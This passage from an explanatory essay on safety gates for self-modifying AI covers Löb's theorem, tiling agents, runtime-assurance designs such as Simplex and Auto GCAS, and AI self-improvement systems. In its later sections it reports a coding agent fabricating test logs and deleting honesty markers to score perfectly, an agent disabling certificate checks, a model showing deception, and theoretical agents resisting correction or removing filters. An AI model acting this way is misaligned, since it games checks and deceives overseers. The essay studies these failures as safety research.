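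Trusting only short proofs doesn't by itself avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of the theorem that goes back to Critch. Suppose a theory proves, for every large enough k, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof no longer than k. Then φ(k) has a proof no longer than k for every k above some threshold. The same effect can help two programs cooperate. If each cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that the other will, both cooperate once the length limit is large enough.

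Löb's theorem restricts a gate differently from Rice's theorem. The impossibility result of Moser and colleagues allows a gate to reject every bad change, as long as it also rejects some good ones. Because of Löb's theorem, those rejected good changes may include replacing the gate with an identical one.

### Two programs that approve themselves

The post on chocolate also contains a program, X, that works. X accepts a successor Y if arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses, and so on along the chain of successors. Formally, the proof must show for every n that if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y.

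X accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. It rejects a program that refuses chocolate, because that program provably loses in one step and X provably doesn't. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, then X is a winner. X cannot lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step. Therefore X cannot lose in two steps, so no successor it accepts can either, and the argument continues for any number of steps.

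Löb's theorem doesn't undermine this test, because the step counts differ. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps. The test requires the same n for both, so the existence of a proof no longer implies the statement itself. Steps can be counted here because a breach of the rule happens at a definite step. A chain could break a rule such as "some program in the chain eventually eats chocolate" without failing at any particular step, so this method would not work for that rule.

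A reader called Wei suggested a variant that accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor that X would reject. For the travel assistant, an upgrade would then be allowed to make the gate stricter but never looser. cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting test but fails Wei's.

Payor instead changes what the gate has to prove:

good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □good(Y)

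Let X accept Y exactly when □good(Y) holds. To show that X is good, arithmetic has to prove that every Y with □good(Y) has □good(Y), which is trivial. So X accepts itself. It also accepts the program that failed to approve itself and every successor that program accepts. The failed program needed a proof in advance that all its later proofs would be correct, whereas Payor's program needs a proof only that each later successor will come with a proof.

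Payor calls this repair brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea thirteen years earlier. It works because the successor happens to search for a proof at the point where the definition needs one. It doesn't extend to a harmless program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of its goodness exists. To approve that program, X would have to get from □□good(Y) to □good(Y), which it can't do because it can't assume that whatever its own theory proves is true.

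Both working programs also depend on the soundness of arithmetic, which they cannot prove. This is a modest weakness for a gate, since people understand Peano arithmetic far better than they understand any AI system, and the company can assume that it is sound. The company can also keep the gate outside the code that the assistant may rewrite, so that the assistant never has to establish that another proof checker is sound. However, the gate then cannot improve along with the assistant. The obstacle also returns if the new planner chooses actions by searching for proofs, because the gate then has to determine whether those proofs are reliable.

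### An untrusted suggester, a proof checker and a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a design that resembles a practical gate more closely. Their agent has a suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody has to trust. After an observation o, the suggester proposes an action a together with a proof. If a checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows its fallback policy. Rewriting its own code is one of the possible actions. The proof must establish the target theorem:

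EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback)

EU is expected utility according to the agent's model of the world. If the fallback is to do nothing, the theorem guarantees that the agent does no worse than one that does nothing. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The designers use the proof to prevent destruction and rely on the suggester for the benefit.

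This is close to the argument for checking only safety, although the specification is a minimum level of expected utility rather than a list of rules. Schmidhuber's relaxed Gödel machine also uses "≥", but it compares a rewrite with everything the current machine might still achieve. Fallenstein and Soares compare it with a simple default, so an upgrade can pass even if it is worse than the current system.

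Now suppose the action is to install a successor with its own suggester, checker and fallback. The old agent can verify that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one. It can also read in the successor's code that the successor will either follow its fallback or take an action that it has proved to be no worse. To conclude that the successor stays above the minimum, the old agent, which reasons in a theory T, needs:

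T ⊢ □′φ → φ

Here □′φ means that the successor's theory T′ proves φ, and φ states that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback. If T′ is the same as the agent's theory T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove that □′φ implies φ for every action only if it proves φ for every action. T would then prove that the new fallback is the worst possible policy. If both theories are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof fails and the agent cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

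A Gödel machine has a further problem because it must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the current machine might happen to find an invalid argument for the best possible policy and adopt that policy. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than carrying on. They show this for a simplified model of the Gödel machine with large, discrete time steps. In that model, comparing rewrites with a harmless default removes this difficulty, but the machine must still trust its successor's proofs.

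### Seven rewrites, and a button that nobody presses

An agent can have some trust in its successor if the successor reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then trust a successor that reasons in T₆, which can trust one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but the sequence still ends.

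Adding an axiom that T's own proofs are true would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with such trust using the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that someone presses a button at some point. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

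An agent that reasons in plain ZFC does press the button, because it cannot prove that its successor will. The Löbian obstacle therefore gives some protection against the paradox, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee this. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the obstacle, suffers from almost the same paradox.

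The paradox arises only when there is no deadline. If the agent must press the button by step 10, at step 10 it has no later self to rely on. A proof at step 9 that the button will still get pressed in time has to show that the successor presses it at step 10.

### Trust in claims about every finite time

For one class of statements, trust can continue indefinitely. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that prove only truths, each of which can vouch for the next. An earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff was consistent, but its theories proved some falsehoods. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares use, for every n:

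Tₙ ⊢ □ₙ₊₁φ → φ, whenever φ has the form "for every t, ψ(t)"

Here □ₙ₊₁φ means that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, and a computer must be able to check ψ(t) for each t. The paper's example of ψ(t) is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", assuming a computer can simulate the environment. The index now rises with each rewrite, so the agent never runs out of theories.

These statements are easier to trust because the old system needs to know only that the successor's theory, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved "for every t, there is no violation up to time t", but a violation occurred at time 500. Simulating the first 500 steps would reveal the violation, and Tₙ₊₁ can reproduce that calculation as a proof. Tₙ₊₁ would then prove both that there is a violation and that there isn't, so it would be inconsistent.

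A consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. Consider a machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and presses a button if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent." The resulting theory proves that the machine will eventually press the button. The machine never will, but no amount of waiting can disprove the claim, because it sets no deadline.

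Stronger kinds of trust cannot always be passed on in this way. A property called 2-consistency guarantees, among other things, that a theory is right when it proves claims of the form "from some day on, this will always hold". One such claim is "The new planner saves more than 10 euros per trip in the long run", which means that from some trip on, the running average stays above 10 euros by some fixed margin. As Łełyk and Walsh (2025) recall in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, no procedure can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. So a system that computes its successors one after another cannot pass on this stronger trust forever. The theorem doesn't settle the case of simpler promises, such as one about a single press of a button.

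This gives safety rules a formal advantage, but every claim that a finite calculation could refute shares it, whether or not the claim concerns harm. Fallenstein and Soares use this to bring expected utility back in. They give later utility less weight, so that the total weight of the future is finite. "This action is at least as good as the fallback" then means that, for all pairs of finite times t and t′, the action's utility up to t, plus the most that could still come afterwards, is at least the fallback's utility up to t′. If that is false, a finite calculation can show it.

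"Strictly better than the fallback" does not have this form, because a finite calculation may not reveal that two options are exactly equal. So by this route the old system can trust its successor's proofs of "no worse", but not its proofs of "better". This matters little in practice, since anything strictly better is also no worse. Discounting also has a drawback, because a disaster far enough in the future hardly changes the total. A rule that must hold for every t gives late disasters the same importance as early ones.

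*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as real and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for a company that reviews its assistant every month, but it gives little assurance about a long chain of successors.

### Which agents keep their goals

Whether a system has any reason to keep its rules also matters, since a capable system may find ways around the gate. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goal, because future versions that share the goal are more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and finds that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

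In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it chooses the policy or the utility function that it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy assumed for later actions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Current or future | Adopts a utility function that is always satisfied |
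| Ignorant | The current one | Current | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless modifications |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it send a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. The hedonistic agent sends the command because its new utility function will give every future the maximum value. The ignorant agent is indifferent to sending it because it doesn't account for the effect on its later moves. The realistic agent doesn't send it, because it judges the outcome by its current utility function, which rewards winning, and predicts that it would win fewer games if it were satisfied with any move.

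The theorem about realistic agents shows that if an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in all situations that actually arise. This holds for all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties, while Hibbard's 2012 result showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The realistic agent's good results and its limits both come from the assumption that it knows what each modification will do. No current AI system satisfies this assumption, and Everitt and colleagues want to relax it.

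Even an ideal realistic agent has safety drawbacks. It resists designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent will try to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

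The result protects a safety rule only as far as the utility function rewards obeying it. Suppose the travel assistant's goal is to cut costs and the approval filter is a separate component. A realistic assistant then has a reason to remove the filter whenever it blocks a cheap booking. If the designers instead write the rule into the utility function, the assistant has a reason to keep the rule, but also a reason to resist the company's attempts to amend it.

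### Expected utility in place of proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also defines trust through preferences. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages in this sense.

Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property can usually tile in isolation. An argument that the assistant will keep its payment rule depends on other facts about the assistant, such as how it compares its options and what it expects its successor to do. If a later version decides differently, the argument no longer covers that version, so all the properties the argument depends on must persist too. This is a serious objection to checking only safety, because the gate would also have to preserve the method of reasoning that it was meant to leave unchecked. The payment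 routine partly answers the objection, since the planner's preferences don't matter while it cannot reach the code that enforces the rule. That answer is weaker if the planner can persuade the staff to change the code.

Demski and colleagues base the agent's decisions on expected utility instead of proof, because Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, and they prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on its behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good. They find this result unsatisfying, because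 an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination failures. Suppose an agent must choose a button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so the theorem has to assume that these failures don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation.

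The strongest assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of a later choice as well as if it knew which action it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned set of notes, allows errors in these estimates. It argues that an error of ε weakens the conclusion by at most ε, and that the average error goes to zero as the agent learns. One of its arguments for this result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, which is a problem for a rule that certain actions must never happen. Occasional violations also remain possible even if the average error goes to zero.

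Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem capable of being strong enough, their solutions look less suspicious, and maximizing expected value seems to be a better description of how agents act. Demski also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to try to prove every action safe. This would involve showing that the properties tile under reasonable assumptions and examining what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

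The first of these reasons is partly speculative because the existing theorems are restricted. When a reader suggested requiring only a high probability that the whole chain of successors accepts chocolate, Payor raised the related worry that one still needs a reason to believe the probabilities are sensible on the safety questions at stake. The case for looking at the whole system is stronger when a rule depends on what the agent wants, as a rule against manipulation does. Checking each action against the payment rule takes little work and requires no theory of the agent's preferences. An agent that only maximizes expected utility would pay without a code whenever it expected to gain enough.

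## Where is safety already checked separately from performance?

Long before anyone built a self-modifying AI, engineers had to rely on components they could not predict. An aircraft has to be safe even if its pilot faints or its flight software is too complex to verify in full. Several engineering designs therefore prove properties of a small part of the system and leave the rest to testing. Current self-modifying AI systems depend almost entirely on tests.

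### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a simple, verified controller that performs adequately backs up a complex one that performs well but can't be verified. A monitor lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still recover from the result, and otherwise hands control to the simple one. This resembles Fallenstein and Soares's suggester, checker and fallback, except that the monitor checks physical states instead of proofs.

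*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting program to show how safety can be checked separately from performance. Suppose a company has verified Bubble Sort, a slow method, but could not verify a much faster program. The fast program may move items only through a small verified routine that cannot add, delete or alter any of them. When it finishes, a checker reads the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does. The same proof covers any future replacement for the fast program, including a person who sorts the list by hand.

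Nobody has to prove that a replacement is faster. A bad one misses its deadline and users wait for Bubble Sort, so they lose at most some time. The premise that a useless upgrade does little harm is true here because the verified program limits the loss.

A sorted list is easy to check, but a single steering command is often neither right nor wrong by itself. The monitor therefore checks whether the system can still recover after the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, make this precise with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set C is a smaller set inside it, which the system never has to leave:

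if x(t₀) is in C, then x(t) is in C for every later t

A car travelling towards a wall at v = 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by B = 8 metres per second every second, needs v²/2B = 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall, the car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor has to keep the distance above v²/2B, with a little extra for the distance the car covers before the next check. If every accepted command leaves the car in the safe set, and braking keeps it there, the car never hits the wall. Lamport used the same kind of invariance proof for the buffer.

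The complex controller doesn't appear in the proof, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller, and the verification gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. The proposal for self-modifying AI needs this property. Sha lists three things that engineers must still verify: that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the monitor, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works despite the faults it is meant to withstand. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guarantee is invalid if the real system departs too far from the mathematical model. They also don't regard the design as a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller.

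Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from commercial aviation. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and should keep the aircraft within the limits that a fallback controller can handle. The fallback controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha counts this controller as simple because engineers understand it well, so confidence in it comes partly from experience.

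Even the backup controller can be an unverified program if a checker can evaluate its plans. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the backup controller repeatedly produces a sequence of commands that should end in a permanently safe state. The system carries out a new command only if such a sequence passes the check, and otherwise continues with the last sequence that passed. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft, this design combined two incorrect collision-avoidance controllers into a safe system.

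Simplex does not check whether the system achieves its goal. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Simplex-style designs for cars mainly check that the car avoids collisions, stays in the drivable area and attempts only manoeuvres it can complete. A car can pass all these checks and still take a route that leaves it unable to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

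### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who fainted in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. They treat the system as the same kind of design as Simplex, with the human pilot as the controller that nobody can verify.

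The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it waits until the last moment before a collision, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The U.S. Air Force also requires the system to activate only when it has to. A system that never let the aircraft descend would prevent ground collisions too, but it would not meet this requirement.

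Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved since the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is older. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying an aircraft into the ground while it is still under control, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence, but not proof, that the design works in service, and the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

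The rule covers very little of what a pilot does. It doesn't require the pilot to fly well, find the target or save fuel, and it doesn't cover collisions with other aircraft, for which the developers built a separate system. But altitude and terrain mean the same thing whether the pilot is a student or an instructor, and they would mean the same if software flew the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the system itself.

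### A proof checker that approves its own replacement

In Simplex, the complex part changes while the monitor stays the same. The theorem prover Milawa replaces even the program that decides which proofs to accept (Davis and Myreen, *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound*, 2015).

Milawa starts with a small core of about 1,700 lines of code, which checks proofs in very small steps. Proofs in this form are easy to check but can become enormous. The user can therefore install a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as a whole chain of propositional reasoning at once. Before the switch, the current checker has to verify a proof of this statement:

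for every formula φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof in the original logic

The new checker can then verify the proof for the next one. Milawa reaches its full strength at the eleventh checker, which accepts steps that use induction or simplify formulas by rewriting them.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop this sequence, because the statement to be proved is only that the new checker proves nothing the original logic couldn't. In the notation used for Löb's theorem, this is □′φ → □φ, where □′ means provable by the new checker and □ means provable in the original logic. Milawa never requires a proof of □φ → φ, which would mean that φ is true if the original logic proves it. No trust is lost at any step, so the sequence could continue indefinitely.

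Someone still has to show that the original logic proves only true statements. Davis and Myreen did this in a separate theorem prover, HOL4, and extended the proof down to the machine code that runs Milawa. They needed a logic that can prove more than Milawa's because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Milawa is the closest existing match to the proposal, since the current system approves a successor on a proof of safety alone. The proof doesn't have to address speed or convenience, so a new checker that rejected every proof would meet the requirement. Users find out by experience whether a checker is useful. The requirement also means that a replacement can make proofs shorter or easier to find, but can't prove any theorem that the original logic couldn't. Milawa would have to reject an upgrade that added an axiom the original logic couldn't prove, even if mathematicians considered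 the axiom true.

### Revising a model and its proof together

The Simplex guarantee depends on a model of the physical world, and a system that learns may discover that its model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to change the model without losing the proof. They write a safety claim in the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe

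This means that a system that starts in a permitted state is still safe after any number of rounds in which the control program acts (ctrl) and the physical world responds (plant). A verification-preserving model update takes such a claim and its proof and produces a new claim with a new proof. For example, if the old model assumes that an obstacle stands still, an update can let the obstacle move in a circle, change the controller to keep away from the whole circle, and add the steps about circular motion to the proof. Other updates insert a measured braking force, allow for errors in the controls, or build a model from recorded data.

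The formal definition requires only that the new claim has a valid proof. In their explanation, Fulton and Platzer add that the update must preserve the original safety property. Without that condition, an update could replace "never hit the obstacle" with "never drive backwards" and still have a valid proof. A gate therefore has to check the claim as well as its proof.

Engineers prepare several models in advance, and the system chooses among them while it runs. It takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road but by only 4 on a wet one, and the car doesn't know which kind of road it is on. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one, so it stays more than 50 metres from obstacles. If it then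 brakes and slows faster than the wet-road model allows, it can discard that model and drive closer.

The main theorem is that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the starting models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it is never eliminated, and every action must be safe under it. If none of the models is accurate, the theorem doesn't apply. In the algorithm as printed, all actions count as safe once observations have eliminated every model, because no models are left to check them against. A designer could fix this by making the car brake when it runs out of models.

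Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor distorts the car's acceleration. In 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method. An ordinary learning algorithm chooses among the permitted actions, and the method also earned more reward, although the proof doesn't require this. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof doesn't cover the program that ran.

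### Self-modifying agents that keep what scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses test results where Schmidhuber required proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how the system keeps an archive of agents, lets one of them propose changes to its own code, and runs the result on programming benchmarks. The archive includes some weaker agents because their descendants may turn out better. The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

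These large gains are in benchmark scores. Sakana AI assumes that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports later work on the same kind of system in which an agent's score only weakly predicted the quality of its descendants, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

No safety rule decided which agents entered the archive. For safety, the researchers relied on a closed test environment, limited web access and human supervision. They found that the agent sometimes invented results. In one case it wrote a log showing that its tests had run and passed, although it had never run them. It later read the log and treated the tests as passed.

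The researchers then asked the system to fix this behaviour. They scored it on honest tool use, relying on special markers to detect invented results. Many of the proposed changes addressed the problem, but in some cases the agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one such agent got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every change. They wanted the agent to stop inventing results, but the score measured whether the detector found any. The check failed because it depended on markers the agent could edit, whereas the travel assistant cannot edit its payment routine.

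A score can also reward unsafe behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the benchmark of another self-modifying agent. Some tasks involved servers whose security certificates would normally fail inspection, a check that protects programs from connecting to an impostor. The agent learned to solve these tasks by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A gate with the rule "never disable certificate checks" might have stopped this at the first step. Pu and colleagues also find that researchers evaluating a revised improvement process concentrate on gains in ability and less often check whether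 the system still keeps its constraints.

Some designs check safety and performance separately. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes RegenHarness, a system that revises the software around a robot's AI model. Each revision must preserve the safety requirements, pass tests of existing abilities, improve a measure chosen in advance and be authorized for release. The part that proposes revisions cannot weaken these conditions. RegenHarness has run on a real four-legged robot, but its developers haven't measured whether its revisions improve performance.

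The requirement that revisions improve performance may be worth keeping. In another robot study in the same review, a simulated system that accepted every revision got worse within a few rounds, while one that kept only those that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. A gate that checked only safety would need another way to prevent such a decline.

### A limit on the total risk of error

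Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, propose a Statistical Gödel Machine that replaces the proof of improvement with a statistical test. The system trains the old and new versions from the same random starting points, called seeds, and records the difference in performance for each seed. Suppose there are n differences, all between a and b, with an average of m. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true average difference:

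m − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The gate accepts the change if this bound is above zero, so a change that makes the system worse passes with probability at most δ.

The designers limit the risk over many changes by dividing a total error budget among the changes. With a budget of 0.1 and six rounds, a schedule that gives each round a share proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on allows an error probability of about 0.041 in the first round and 0.007 in the sixth. The probability of ever accepting a harmful change is then at most 0.1. Wu and colleagues also propose using the budget only on changes that pass a quick preliminary test, which leaves more of it for promising ones.

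They tried ten rounds of changes to the training settings of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. The gate accepted one change, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 seeds. On a harder image set, one change scored 2.9 percentage points better in the preliminary test but 4 points worse in a longer one. The gate rejected this change, which a less careful procedure would have adopted.

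However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because it depends on an assumption about how much accuracy can change. In principle, accuracy can change by anything from −100 to +100 points. With that range, 30 seeds and the entire budget of 0.1, the formula subtracts about 39 points from the average. A gain of 5.5 points can pass only if one assumes that the differences fall in a much narrower range.

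Wu and colleagues' default version of the test has a different problem. It keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1, grows when trials favour the new version and shrinks when they don't. With δ = 0.1, the gate accepts a change once the total reaches 10, but the published procedure doesn't reset the total between changes. If a good change leaves it at 12 and the next change lowers normalized performance by 0.01 in each of ten trials, the total falls only to 12 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 10.9. The gate then accepts a harmful change because of evidence for the previous one. Restarting from 1 for each change and dividing the error budget among the changes would avoid this.

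In the Statistical Gödel Machine, a "harmful" change is one that lowers measured performance. The method is therefore an improvement gate, and it would accept a change that raised accuracy but broke a safety rule. The same method could count rule violations instead of measuring accuracy, but detecting rare violations takes a huge number of trials. For example, commercial aviation requires the worst failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

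### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

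This is a veto on safety grounds, separate from how capable the model was. It shows that a company can apply such a veto even when a delay is costly, and OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the decision depended on human judgement about what counts as deception, and on tests that covered only some of the situations the model could meet. A veto on release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally, which matters if the model can help build its successor.

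### A verifier that passed its own system's failures

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* mentions a robot agent that saved a faulty test of its own success. The example comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who studied how AI agents learn to control robots in *SEAR*. In one part of the study, agents practised in simulation without instructions or an outside judge, so each had to build its own way of detecting success.

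An agent running Claude Opus 5 wrote a verifier to decide whether it had placed an object correctly, and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. Only three of these had failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so a verifier that only detected movement could have passed the calibration. The verifier later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the verifier reported success, 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also saved the verifier's result in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

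This run succeeded in 4.6% of its final tests, while two runs with the same setup but no verifier succeeded in 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of the difference may be chance, since Wang and colleagues found that identical setups can differ by up to 20 points, but the 91% error rate doesn't depend on that comparison. The verifier checked for success, not safety, but a safety test could fail in the same way if the system being judged also builds the test and nobody rechecks it.

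Other verifiers get worse as the system they judge gets better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for AI training, reports a grader that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This grader had no correct answers to compare with, so it judged how convincing each answer was, and a better model's mistakes are probably more convincing. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that when a system searches for whatever the verifier will accept, even one rare kind of mistake by the verifier can make the score useless, because the search will find it.

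### Rules whose terms stay the same

The cases with proofs use rules whose terms keep their meaning while the system changes, whereas the AI cases mostly use terms that someone has to interpret.

| Case | Proof or test | Left unchecked | Terms of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Proof that the backup can recover, given a model | Quality of the complex controller | Position, speed, stability |
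| Ground-collision avoidance | Flight tests and record in service | Everything except hitting the ground | Altitude, terrain |
| Milawa | Proof that a new checker adds no theorems | Speed and usefulness | Formula, proof |
| Model updates | Proof of safety if one model is accurate | Reward | Position, speed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark scores | Safety rules | Tasks solved |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Limit on the risk of getting worse | Safety rules | Accuracy, reward |
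| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Behaviour outside the tests | Deception, authorized tasks |
| Robot's own verifier | Sixteen attempts | Failures with movement | Successful placement |

Milawa is the best evidence for this pattern because its reasoning does change. The eleventh checker accepts single steps that the original checker would reject. The proof still works because the original logic's definition of a theorem never changes.

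Fixed terms are not enough for a proof, though. Accuracy means the same before and after a change to an image classifier, but no theory predicts how the change will affect accuracy, so Wu and colleagues have to use statistics. Fixed terms also don't guarantee that the system's information is right. For example, "altitude above the ground" has a clear meaning, but an aircraft can still hit a hill that is missing from its map.

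The pattern may also have other explanations. The proved rules are narrow, and engineers can keep the checker out of reach of the system it checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its honesty test by removing markers, and it might also have defeated a test written in terms of altitude if it could have edited the altimeter. There are too few cases to tell how much of the success comes from stable terms and how much from a protected checker.

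None of the systems proved safe had to handle a change in the concepts its rule uses. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control comes closest, since it replaces one model of the world with another, but all its models describe the road in terms of position and speed.

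## Can an upgrade keep every rule and become dangerous by reasoning worse?

In Simplex, engineers can replace the complex controller with a worse one and the car still won't hit the wall, because a separate monitor calculates the stopping distance. Many safety rules have no such monitor. They require the system to avoid actions it expects to be harmful, so they protect people only as well as the system predicts harm. This is the main difficulty for premise 1, that an upgrade with no benefit does little harm.

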